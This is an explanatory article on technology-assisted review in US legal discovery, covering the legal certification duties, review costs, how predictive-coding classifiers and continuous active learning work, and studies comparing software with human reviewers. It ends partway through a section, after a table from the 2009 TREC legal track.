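# Technology-assisted review in legal discovery: how courts accepted machine reading and what replaced reading by lawyers

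## Why lawyers could no longer read the documents

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is the use of software to predict which documents in a large collection one side of a lawsuit must hand over to the other. Lawyers supply examples or written instructions, the software applies them to the whole collection, and no one reads most of the documents it rates as irrelevant. US courts began to approve the practice in 2012, when most people in the trade called it predictive coding. In the largest cases, it replaced the older routine of having lawyers look at each document before deciding whether to hand it over.

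### What each side owes the other

Before trial, in the stage called discovery (disclosure, in England), each side can request documents from the other and from outsiders. The requesting party describes the kinds of documents it wants, and the producing party searches its own files and hands over what fits. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of the field for computer scientists, call this asymmetric because one side has to describe documents it has never seen, while the other searches on its opponent's behalf. U.S. federal rules make the two sides meet early to agree on a plan, partly to limit the gamesmanship this invites. Many legal systems have nothing like discovery. In Germany, for example, a party to a lawsuit can demand only documents it can identify one by one.

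A document is responsive if it falls within the request, even if it does not matter to the outcome. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) explains that a single fragment of text that bears on a contested issue makes the whole document relevant, and that lawyers word their requests to catch "any and all" such documents. English courts apply a narrower test, which covers the documents a party relies on and those that help or harm either side's case. The American standard therefore puts more weight on finding everything.

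A party may withhold a responsive document if it is privileged. The usual examples are a client's exchanges with a lawyer and material that a lawyer prepared for the litigation. The party must disclose that it is withholding the document and describe it well enough for the other side to contest the claim. If a party produces a privileged document by mistake, it can demand the document back, but the opponent may have read it by then, and a judge may decide that a careless party has given up the privilege. Reviewers therefore have to decide both whether each document is responsive and whether it is privileged, and the second decision needs a lawyer's training. Firms often review for privilege separately, after they have identified the responsive documents.

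### What the signing lawyer certifies

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs discovery in the federal courts, and most states model their own rules on the federal ones. Under Rule 26(g), at least one lawyer, or the party itself if it has no lawyer, must sign every response to a discovery request. The signer certifies, to the best of his or her "knowledge, information, and belief formed after a reasonable inquiry", that the response is consistent with the rules and the law, has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay, and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome given the needs of the case. The signer does not have to certify that every responsive document has been found.

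The words "complete and correct" in Rule 26(g) have caused much confusion. They apply to a "disclosure", meaning the information each side must volunteer without waiting for a request, such as the witnesses and documents it may use for its own case. Oard and Webber write at one point that the producing lawyer must certify a production as complete and correct, although they also say that the law asks for reasonable effort, not perfection. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination suit in New York against an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary MSL, objected to the software on the same reading of the rule. Magistrate Judge Peck held in his *Opinion and Order* (2012) that they had misread it. He added that with over three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method, which applies to human reading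 as much as to software.

A judge must still sanction a lawyer who signs an improper certification without substantial justification, and a party that learns its response was materially incomplete must correct it. But both duties depend on what the lawyer did and came to know, so a document that nobody opens will rarely trigger the duty to correct.

The rules impose a duty to inquire, but they also limit how much inquiry the other side can demand. The Supreme Court of the United States' *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015) made this limit, proportionality, part of the definition of what is discoverable. Since December 1, 2015, a party can obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, which side has access to the information, what each side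 can afford, how much the material would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. A similar test had appeared further down in the rule, as a limit that judges had to impose on discovery otherwise allowed. The judiciary's U.S. Courts website lists a later amendment to Rule 26, in force since December 2025, but the current text in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* keeps the 2015 wording on proportionality and the older wording on the signature.

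Cost is therefore part of the legal question. A search can be legally inadequate because it missed too much, but the law also limits demands that would cost too much to meet.

### Reading everything in order

When business records were on paper, a reasonable inquiry meant searching the filing cabinets by hand, then checking the responsive documents for privilege. This was slow but feasible, because secretaries filed the paper centrally and most conversation left no record. With email and networked computers, employees wrote and stored documents themselves, on many devices, and conversations that once left no record stayed on a server. Amendments to the federal rules in 2006 made explicit that all of this was open to discovery.

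Law firms at first reviewed electronic documents the same way they had reviewed paper. Junior lawyers went through the collection one document at a time, on screen or even on printouts, and tagged each one. Lawyers call this linear review, and its cost rises in proportion to the number of documents.

RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study of what large companies spend on discovery, reports that the highest claimed review speeds were about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. RAND regarded this as close to a physical limit. In 36 seconds, a trained speed reader can skim some 600 words and understand about half of them, which leaves no time to open the next document or think about how to classify the current one. At 100 documents an hour, reading the three million emails in *Da Silva Moore* would take 30,000 hours, or 15 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

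Measured speeds are mostly much lower. Oard and Webber cite an average of just under 25 documents an hour for the people who judged documents in the 2006 legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of public tests of search technology. Speeds ranged from 12 to 67 depending on the topic. They also cite a practitioner who put the industry average at 50 to 60. At 25 an hour, the same emails would take 120,000 hours to read, or a year's work for 60 people.

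MSL estimated that reviewing and producing 40,000 documents would cost $200,000, or $5 each. At that rate, all three million would cost $15 million. MSL was arguing for a small review when it gave the estimate, so it had no reason to make the price look low.

A second set of figures comes from *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case about three aircraft hangars that collapsed in a snowstorm in 2010. The court let Landow, a defendant, use predictive coding over other parties' objections. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* describes about 250 gigabytes of material, which it says "could easily" amount to more than two million documents. A contractor had arrived at the 250 gigabytes by removing duplicates and system files from more than eight terabytes of disk images and adding an estimate for newer files. The memorandum estimates that a first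 reading for relevance alone would take over 20,000 hours and cost more than two million dollars.

These numbers come from Landow, which wanted to use the software, and the document count is extrapolated from gigabytes. But the estimate assumes fast reading, which lowers the hours. Two million documents in 20,000 hours is 100 an hour, a rate RAND thought hardly anyone could beat. At the TREC average of 25 an hour, the job would have taken 80,000 hours. Landow's estimate works out to $1 a document, or $100 an hour. At that hourly rate, reading 25 documents an hour would cost $4 a document, so speed alone could explain most of the gap between Landow's $1 and MSL's $5. Neither figure comes with a breakdown, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

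Review was the largest expense in the data RAND collected from eight very large companies on 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. In the typical case, it accounted for about 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents, compared with 19 percent for processing the files and 8 percent for collecting them. The companies were volunteers and chose their own cases, and RAND warns against generalizing to other litigants. Still, review accounted for at least 70 percent of the cost in more than half of the cases, so the result is not due to a few extreme ones.

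RAND also examined ways to make human reading cheaper and found little left to save. Pay for contract lawyers in the United States probably could not fall any further. Firms in India and the Philippines charged less, but sending documents abroad raised problems of security, supervision and privilege. Software could group near-identical documents or gather emails into conversations, but someone still had to read them unless lawyers were willing to apply one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at a time. The cost of review would have had to fall by about three quarters to match that of processing, the next largest expense. RAND admitted that this target was arbitrary and thought predictive coding could meet it, though none of the eight companies was using it for review at the time.

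In 2026, having lawyers read documents still costs more than generative AI review, in which a large language model follows written instructions to judge each document. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) collected 47 responses from people in the business. Of the 23 who gave per-document prices for both generative AI review and lawyers reading on site, 18 put the AI in a wholly lower price band, and none put it in a higher one. The other five gave bands that touched or could not be ranked. The sample is tiny, the prices are self-reported, and Robinson is marketing chief of a company that sells such reviews. The per-document price also leaves out human checks and files the software cannot process, so the difference in total cost may be smaller.

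### Searching by keyword

Long before predictive coding, lawyers used keyword searches to avoid reading every document. They picked words that a relevant document ought to contain, ran a search, and read only the hits. Better searches combined terms with operators such as AND and OR, or required two words to occur near each other. In 2010, Oard and colleagues described ordinary practice as cruder, with one side alone thinking up a list of keywords and telling its staff to search for them.

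In the US government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies, filed in 1999, government staff searched 18 million White House emails with queries carefully built by hand and got 200,000 hits. Twenty-five people then spent six months reading those hits one by one for relevance and privilege. At that pace, the same team would have needed 45 years to read all 18 million.

Keyword search misses documents that misspell a name or use another word for the same thing, and it returns documents that use the chosen word when discussing something else. In a trial run on Landow's files, 85 percent of the documents containing "inspection" were irrelevant. Early experiments found that keyword searches also missed many relevant documents. As collections grew, so did the number of hits, and someone had to read them in order.

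Nearly 99 percent of the White House emails in the tobacco case went unread because they lacked certain words. Lawyers had been working this way for years by 2012, when predictive coding offered a new method of choosing which documents to leave unread.

### Counting what a search finds and misses

Arguments about any of these methods use the same few measures. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents and someone knows whether each one is responsive, though in a real case no one ever does. A review marks 200 as responsive and sets aside the other 800.

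| | Actually responsive | Actually not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Set aside (the null set) | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, or richness, is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, here 100 of 1,000 documents, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that are responsive, here 80 of 200, or 40 percent. The 800 documents set aside form the null set, most of which no human reads in a real review. Elusion is the share of the null set that is responsive, here 20 of 800, or 2.5 percent.

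Recall matters most to the requesting party, which wants the 20 missing documents. Low precision costs the producing party money if its lawyers read the 120 false hits before handing anything over. Otherwise, the requesting party has to sort through them.

Elusion is easy to misread because it can be low even when a review misses many responsive documents. The review in the table missed 20 documents, a fifth of the responsive ones, but its elusion was only 2.5 percent. A review that marked nothing as responsive would have a recall of zero and an elusion equal to the prevalence, which is 10 percent in the table. If only 1 percent of the collection were responsive, that review's elusion would be 1 percent. A low elusion can also mean a large number of missed documents when the null set is large. In a collection of three million documents with the proportions in the table, the null set would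 hold 2.4 million documents, and 60,000 of them would be responsive.

Prevalence, recall, precision and elusion describe only the documents already collected. Before review starts, the producing party narrows its files by employee, date range and file type, and Oard and Webber point out that this can also discard responsive documents. For example, an employee whom nobody connected with the dispute may have received a copy of an important message. If that employee's mailbox was never collected, the recall figure will not reflect the loss.

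## How the software learns to sort documents

Predictive coding software first turns the text of each collected file into a list of numbers. The simplest method counts words and ignores their order. Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review*, described each document by how often it used each of 20,000 words. Many programs also give extra weight to words that are rare in the collection, because a word like "truss" distinguishes documents better than "meeting" does.

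Lawyers read some of the documents and code each one as responsive or not. The first documents they code are called the seed set, and all the coded documents the software learns from are called the training set. A program called a classifier uses the training set to work out how strongly each word indicates that a document is or isn't responsive.

### A score for each document

One common classifier is logistic regression. It adds up the evidence from the words in a document and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

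z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is the count of one word in the document, and each w is the weight of that word. The constant b is the score of a document that contains none of the words, and is usually well below zero because most documents are not responsive.

Training finds the values of b and the weights that best fit the lawyers' coding. Each document in the training set adds a penalty, which is −ln(score) if the lawyers coded it responsive and −ln(1 − score) if they did not. The software adjusts b and the weights to make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty is largest when the score is far from the lawyers' coding. A responsive document with a score of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total, but one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6.

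Suppose the request is for documents about why a hangar roof collapsed, and training has produced weights for four words. Email A reads "The weld on the north roof cracked under the snow." Email B reads "Snow again, so lunch is off."

| | Weight | Count in email A | Count in email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (b) | −3.0 | | |
| weld | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| roof | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
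| lunch | −2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total (z)** | | **1.5** | **−4.0** |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **0.02** |

Both emails contain "snow", so a keyword search for it would return both, and the word raises their scores by the same amount. Their scores differ because of the other words. A real classifier adds up the weights of thousands of words in the same way, and no lawyer chooses those weights.

### Where the cut-off falls

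The software scores all the documents nobody has coded yet and ranks them from highest to lowest. Someone then picks a cut-off. Lawyers usually read everything above it before handing anything over, although some parties produce those documents unread. The documents below the cut-off form the null set.

Chhatwal and colleagues give the example of a collection of 300,000 documents, of which 50,000 are responsive. The producing party wants 75 percent recall, or 37,500 responsive documents. Lawyers have already found 7,000 by coding 10,000 documents for training, so they need 30,500 more. If the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining documents contain that many, the cut-off goes after them. The lawyers read 70,000 documents in all, or 23.3 percent of the collection. The 230,000 documents they don't read include 12,500 responsive ones.

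A lower cut-off would find more of those 12,500 documents but require more reading. In a real case, nobody knows in advance how many documents are responsive, so the producing party has to estimate where the cut-off should go. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes the usual tool, a control set. Lawyers code this random sample separately from the training set so that they can compare the software's scores with human decisions it has not learned from.

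### Choosing what the lawyers code

Systems differ most in how they choose the training documents. The simplest design is random training, in which lawyers code a random sample, the classifier learns from it, and the lawyers add more random documents until the results look good enough. In some versions, the lawyers pick the examples themselves instead.

In uncertainty sampling, the software starts from a seed set, then sends the lawyers the documents whose scores are closest to 0.5. A document with a score of 0.98 probably resembles many that they have already coded, so coding it would change the weights very little. Once further coding no longer seems to improve the classifier, training stops and the software ranks the rest of the collection for the last time.

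Continuous active learning trains the classifier throughout the review rather than in a separate stage beforehand. The software sends reviewers the highest-scoring documents they have not yet read, retrains on their decisions, re-ranks the rest and sends the next batch. This continues until few responsive documents turn up, although deciding when to stop is a separate problem. Each version of the classifier is needed only to choose the next batch. By the end, a person has read every document marked responsive, and the null set consists of the documents that never ranked high enough to be read.

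All of these designs need some responsive examples, and random sampling is a poor way to find them when they are rare. If one document in 400 is responsive, lawyers will read 400 on average to find one. A keyword search is faster, and it does less harm here than in older practice because documents without the keywords stay in the collection and can still rise in the ranking later.

### The 2014 comparison

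In 2014, Cormack, a computer scientist, and Grossman, a lawyer, compared these designs in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. Many in the legal trade believed at the time that seed sets had to be random, because a lawyer's choice of keywords might bias the software. Cormack and Grossman tested this on eight review tasks. Four used requests from the 2009 TREC legal track, all run on one collection of documents from the energy company Enron, and the other four came from actual legal matters.

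Cormack and Grossman simulated the human reviewer. Whenever the software needed a decision on a document, they supplied the one a reviewer had made in an earlier review, mistakes included. They measured recall against a separate, more careful set of judgments. Every design used the same classifier, a support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights. They repeated most of the experiments with logistic regression and got similar results. The features were overlapping four-character pieces of text, so "inspection" became "insp", "nspe", "spec" and so on. The software took documents in batches of 1,000.

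The table shows how many documents, in thousands, reviewers had to read to reach 75 percent recall, including those read for training.

| Matter | Collection size | Prevalence | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling, best case | Uncertainty sampling, training stopped at 2,000 | Random training, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
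| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

"Best case" means that Cormack and Grossman compared every possible training size afterward and picked the one that needed the least reading, which no lawyer could do during a review. Even with this advantage, random training required more reading than continuous active learning in all eight matters. In Matter A the difference was 74,000 documents, or 740 hours of work at RAND's top speed of 100 documents an hour.

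Uncertainty sampling came close to continuous active learning, and tied with it twice, but only in its best case. In Matter 201, stopping the training at 2,000 documents raised the total from 7,000 documents to 237,000. Continuous active learning had a practical advantage because nobody had to guess when to stop training.

The experiments also gave evidence against using random seed sets. With a random seed set instead of a non-random one, continuous active learning usually did about as well or slightly worse, but in Matter 203 it did much worse. Only two of the 1,000 seed documents were responsive, and reviewers had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75 percent recall, compared with about 543,000 if they had read the collection in random order.

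Cormack and Grossman developed continuous active learning and promote it, so results from other researchers would be useful. They published their test software so that others could repeat the work. A bigger limitation is that responsive documents made up less than 4 percent of every collection. Cormack and Grossman expected the gap between continuous and random training to narrow where responsive documents were more common, but they had no such collection to test.

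### Later tests and disputes

Chhatwal and colleagues used five such collections, in which between 3.6 and 40.2 percent of the documents were responsive or, in two cases, privileged. They concluded that continuous active learning was not the most efficient method in most instances and that random sampling worked well, and they said they had debunked a myth.

Their figures support a milder conclusion. At 75 percent recall, the reading required by continuous active learning and by uncertainty sampling differed by less than one percentage point of the collection in all five collections. At 90 percent recall, uncertainty sampling required up to three points less reading than continuous active learning in four collections and slightly more in the fifth. Random training required more reading than either method in every collection at both recall levels. At 75 percent recall, it required 1.6 to 9.5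 points more than continuous active learning, and the two largest gaps were in the collections with the lowest prevalence. These figures also come from stopping points chosen with hindsight. The results of the two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions do, and the narrower gaps at high prevalence fit what Cormack and Grossman had expected.

Chhatwal and colleagues tested classifiers on documents held back from training. Classifiers trained on top-ranked documents usually did worse at high recall than those trained by uncertainty sampling or on random documents, probably because the top-ranked documents were too much alike to add new information. The difference matters a great deal if the classifier has to sort the rest of the collection on its own, but less in continuous active learning, where reviewers have already read most of the responsive documents by the time they stop.

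Another objection was the amount of computing required. With three million responsive documents and batches of 1,000, the software would have to retrain and rescore the collection at least 3,000 times. Cormack and Grossman responded with a scalable version that trains on a sample. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that it can train on 2,000 coded documents and score 1.4 million in eight seconds, once the text has been converted to numbers. In their test on a smaller set of documents from the US opioid litigation, this older kind of classifier performed about as well as a commercial generative AI tool.

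In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) tried to remove the remaining human choices from the process. Their method starts with a single relevant document, which can be the wording of the request itself. The classifier also needs irrelevant examples, so in each round the software treats 100 randomly chosen documents as irrelevant, which most of them are. The first batch is one document, and each later batch is about a tenth larger than the one before. On the four Enron tasks, this version reached 75 percent recall after 2,200 to 8,300 documents, compared with 3,400 to 9,400 for a version that began with 1,000 seed documents. The choice of starting document made little difference.

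A closely related program that used logistic regression became the baseline in the Total Recall track, which TREC ran in 2015 and 2016. Teams submitted documents to a server that immediately told them whether each one was relevant, and they tried to find nearly all the relevant documents with as few submissions as possible. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2016) reports that no entry in either year consistently found more with less effort than the baseline. Cormack and Grossman had written the baseline and helped to run the track, but other participants also found it hard to beat. One team's summary in NIST's *Proceedings* (2015) calls it "extremely strong".

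In 2016 the teams also had to say when they would have stopped. On 34 topics in 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida, the baseline's recall at that point averaged about 95 percent, and the two teams that used human searchers averaged about 74 percent. One of them, the e-Discovery Team, was led by lawyers who combined machine ranking with their own searches. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2016), they read 6,957 documents, or about 205 per topic, whereas the baseline could not stop until the server had rejected more than 1,000 documents.

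The lawyers also disputed the scoring. The e-Discovery Team (2017) said that the official relevance judgments contained errors on most topics, and that correcting them raised its own recall from 75 to 92 percent. Because the team made the corrections itself, they cannot settle the dispute, but it was right that the score depends on who judges relevance. When Grossman and colleagues measured the baseline against three other assessors one at a time, its recall fell to between 70 and 73 percent. Against the majority view of the three, it was 88 percent.

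In 2015, the lawyers reported that they did significantly better than every other entry on the one topic out of thirty that called for legal analysis. This is their own account of a single topic, though word counts might be expected to do badly on that kind of topic.

### What a score leaves out

The classifier ranks documents by how much they resemble the coded examples. It has no representation of the lawsuit, who the people are or what either side must prove. A classifier that counts words treats "Smith warned Jones about the weld" and "Jones warned Smith about the weld" as identical, even if the case depends on which of them knew.

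Suppose a third email in the hangar case reads "It gave way exactly where you said it would. Call me, don't write." A lawyer would notice this email because it suggests that somebody predicted the failure. But the email contains none of the four weighted words, so its total is −3 and its score is 0.05, barely above the email about lunch. It would rank higher only if other words in it, or in its address lines, had appeared in documents that lawyers coded as responsive.

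A high score does not mean that a document is important. A hundred routine messages about roof welds could all rank above the one that decides the case, and the only explanation for the order is the software's weights.

The 2016 track tested whether such systems miss the most important documents more often than the rest. Assessors identified the "key" documents among the relevant ones in the Bush emails. The baseline had found about 97 percent of those, slightly more than its 95 percent for relevant documents overall. This is good evidence that important documents often use the same vocabulary as ordinary ones. But the topics were subjects such as bottled water and slot machines, which officials had little reason to avoid naming, and people who are hiding something may write differently.

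### Where the sorting fails

The software can tolerate many coding mistakes if they are unrelated to one another. In Matter A of the 2014 study, fewer than a third of the documents that the simulated reviewer marked responsive were responsive by the final standard, yet continuous active learning still reached 75 percent recall after 11,000 documents. Each weight depends on many documents, so unrelated errors partly cancel out. Errors from a shared misunderstanding do not cancel out in this way. If all the reviewers wrongly believe that invoices fall outside the request, the classifier will push every invoice down the ranking. Chhatwal and colleagues warn that large teams are more likely to disagree about what counts as responsive, and that the software may then keep sending them the wrong kind of document.

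In the 2026 study, a subject expert rejected 61 percent of the documents that the first reviewers had marked responsive, and the reviewers had rejected 34 percent of those the expert accepted. A classifier trained on the reviewers' decisions agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers did, but this difference may be due to chance because the expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents.

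Files with little or no text are a more basic problem. A photograph of a cracked weld has no words to count, and neither does a scanned letter until other software has converted the image to text. When every count is zero, the score depends only on the constant. Spreadsheets may contain mostly figures and a few column headings. Parties have to review such files in some other way.

The classifier can also miss relevant spreadsheets because spreadsheets are rare. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper gives the example of a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with one percent of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 1,000 emails, ten of them relevant, and about 100 spreadsheets, on average one of them relevant. But there is a 37 percent chance that none of the spreadsheets would be relevant. The classifier could then treat the typical features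 of a spreadsheet as signs of irrelevance and give the 1,000 relevant spreadsheets a low rank.

Very short messages give the classifier few words to score. "Yes, do it" may be the most important message in a case, but only the message before it shows why. The 2016 track included 800,000 tweets, and the baseline still found 93 percent of the relevant ones before its stopping point. Tweets usually name their subject, though, unlike many replies in a chat between colleagues.

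The same difficulty arises with any kind of responsive document that the training set lacks. In a collection of Reuters news stories, two topics had no relevant examples in the standard training set, and a classifier trained on it failed completely on both. Continuous active learning is less prone to this problem because each responsive document that reviewers find can lead to others that share some of its words. Still, on a few topics in the 2015 experiments, it found almost nothing beyond the document it started with. Cormack and Grossman point out that a user would notice this and could try another starting point.

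It is harder to notice when a review finds plenty of documents but misses one kind entirely. To test for this, assessors in the 2016 track sorted the relevant Bush emails into 348 subtopics. The baseline's average recall across the subtopics was 95 percent, the same as for whole topics, so it did not generally miss the less common ones. But it could still have missed a few subtopics altogether. The assessors also could sort only the emails that the organizers had found with keyword searches and machine learning, so the 348 subtopics would not include any group of relevant emails that both methods had missed.

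## How accurate human reviewers are, compared with software

In 2007 the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, disputed many lawyers' assumption that the surest way to find responsive documents was to have people read the whole collection. It called this a myth but regarded the merits of the alternatives as an open question. Judges needed an answer before they could approve predictive coding, because the law requires a reasonable search and reading was the accepted example of one. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, reviewed the earlier research and added their own comparison. Magistrate Judge Peck, who had commented on a draft of the article, cited it the next year in *Da Silva Moore*.

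### A search that found a fifth

The oldest study in this literature tested keyword searching, not reading. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published an experiment on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a computer-controlled train in San Francisco's BART system, which had failed to stop at the end of the line. For each of 51 requests, skilled paralegals ran searches, printed the results for review and revised their terms until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers in the case judge them. They estimated that average recall was about 20 percent. Precision was 79 percent, so most of what the searchers saw was relevant, and they had little sign that anything was missing.

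Vocabulary caused much of the trouble. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, recount that people on BART's side wrote about "the unfortunate incident", while the victims' side wrote about an "accident" or a "disaster". Other documents also mentioned only a "problem" or a "situation". Blair and Maron thought nobody could predict all the words. Gerard Salton, another retrieval researcher, replied that the searchers could have raised recall by broadening their queries and accepting more irrelevant results.

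The experiment is good evidence against trusting a searcher's feeling that a search is complete, but not against having people read the documents. Blair and Maron wanted people to read each document and assign index terms to it, and their recall estimate depends on the lawyers having judged the sample correctly.

### How often readers agree

Researchers can test how consistently people judge documents by giving several people the same ones and comparing their decisions. Ellen Voorhees did this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), with three assessors for each of 49 TREC topics. All were retrieval professionals, and one of the three had written the topic. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents both assessors marked relevant divided by the number marked relevant by at least one. If two people mark 100 documents each and 60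 are the same, they have marked 140 different documents, and the overlap is 60/140, or 43 percent. The three pairs of assessors had overlaps of 42, 43 and 49 percent. Voorhees concluded that software could not realistically score above 65 percent precision at 65 percent recall, because people agreed with one another only that much.

Even this level of agreement may be overstated. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), by the retrieval researcher William Webber and two colleagues, notes that the other two assessors judged about 91 percent of the documents that the original assessor had accepted, but only about 14 percent of those that the original assessor had rejected. The sample therefore left out many documents that the original assessor had rejected but the other two would have accepted. Correcting for this lowers the overlap with the original assessor from 42 to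 30 percent for one of them and from 49 to 35 percent for the other.

In studies of legal review, legal training and a precise request did not appear to make reviewers more consistent. Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants at the software company Autonomy, compared seven groups of reviewers who had judged the same documents. All seven groups agreed on only 43 percent of the documents (34 percent not responsive and 9 percent responsive). Roitblat and colleagues report that in the 2008 TREC legal track, new assessors judged relevant just 58 percent of a small sample of documents that earlier assessors had judged relevant. They also judged relevant 18 percent of those that the earlier assessors had judged irrelevant.

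Comparisons between systems change less than the scores themselves when a different assessor judges relevance. Voorhees found that changing the assessor barely altered the ranking of search systems, and *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports the same result from new assessors on a newer collection. An assessor's quirks usually have little to do with the differences between systems, so a claim that one system found more than another is safer than a claim that either found 75 percent. But Webber and his colleagues warned that this may not hold where people do much of the searching, as they do in legal review, because the result can then depend on whether the searchers and the assessors understood the request in the same way.

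### Reading Verizon's documents again

Roitblat and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to compare software with a real review. The US Department of Justice had requested documents to examine Verizon's acquisition of MCI. Over about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, and Verizon handed over 176,440 items.

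About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two e-discovery companies also ran their systems on the collection. Roitblat and colleagues then measured all four against the original review. The table includes F1, a score that combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

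F1 lies closer to the lower of recall and precision. A review with 40 percent recall and 60 percent precision has an F1 of 48 percent.

| | Marked responsive | Agreement with original | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 28.0% |
| Human team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% | 27.3% |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 34.1% |
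| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 37.8% |

Recall was similar for people and software, and the software was more precise. Roitblat and colleagues argued that if the accepted practice was reasonable, so was a method that reproduced its results at least as well as a second human review did. This argument is about the legal standard and would hold even if both methods were poor.

The agreement figures are less impressive than they look because the original reviewers marked just under 10 percent of the sample responsive. Someone who marked nothing would have agreed with them on 90 percent of the documents, more than either system did. The systems marked fewer documents than the human teams, which in itself raised their agreement. Roitblat and colleagues also used measures that correct for this problem, and the software still scored higher.

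A bigger difficulty is that nobody knew which documents were responsive. The two human teams disagreed on 1,487 of the 5,000 documents, and Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the researchers, decided which team was right about each. Grossman and Cormack rescored the teams' original decisions against the resulting standard. Team A's recall rose from 49 to 77 percent, and Team B's rose from 54 to 84 percent.

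By the same standard, the original review, which cost $13.6 million, had found only 216 of 955 responsive documents in the sample, a recall of 23 percent. This figure is no more reliable than the others. The new teams may have read the request more broadly than the original lawyers, and the decisions on which those teams agreed make up 70 percent of the standard. One of the software systems had also been trained partly on Oot's decisions, so those decisions could not fairly test the software. Grossman and Cormack considered the study inconclusive because changing the standard affected the scores much more than replacing people with software did.

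### The TREC 2009 comparison

The TREC legal track, which ran from 2006 to 2011, had a better way to settle what counted as responsive. In its interactive task, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority had the final say on each mock request. Teams could consult this lawyer during the task and combine software and human reading however they liked. The organizers then had reviewers judge a sample of about 7,000 documents per topic, using the Topic Authority's written guidelines. Teams could appeal to the Topic Authority if they thought a reviewer had made a mistake. The truth standard combined the Topic Authority's rulings with the decisions nobody had appealed.

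Grossman and Cormack realized they could score the reviewers, as well as the teams, against this standard. They used five topics from 2009, when the collection was 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. H5, a San Francisco company, had worked on the topic about destroying or keeping documents, and the University of Waterloo, whose team included Cormack, had worked on the other four. The reviewers were mainly law students for Topics 201 and 202 and professional document reviewers for the rest.

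| Topic | Subject | Recall: team | Recall: reviewers | Precision: team | Precision: reviewers | F1: team | F1: reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| 202 | Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| 203 | Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% | 76.9% | 16.7% |
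| 204 | Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% | 80.1% | 30.2% |
| 207 | Football | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| **Average** | | **76.7%** | **59.3%** | **84.7%** | **31.7%** | **80.0%** | **36.0%** |

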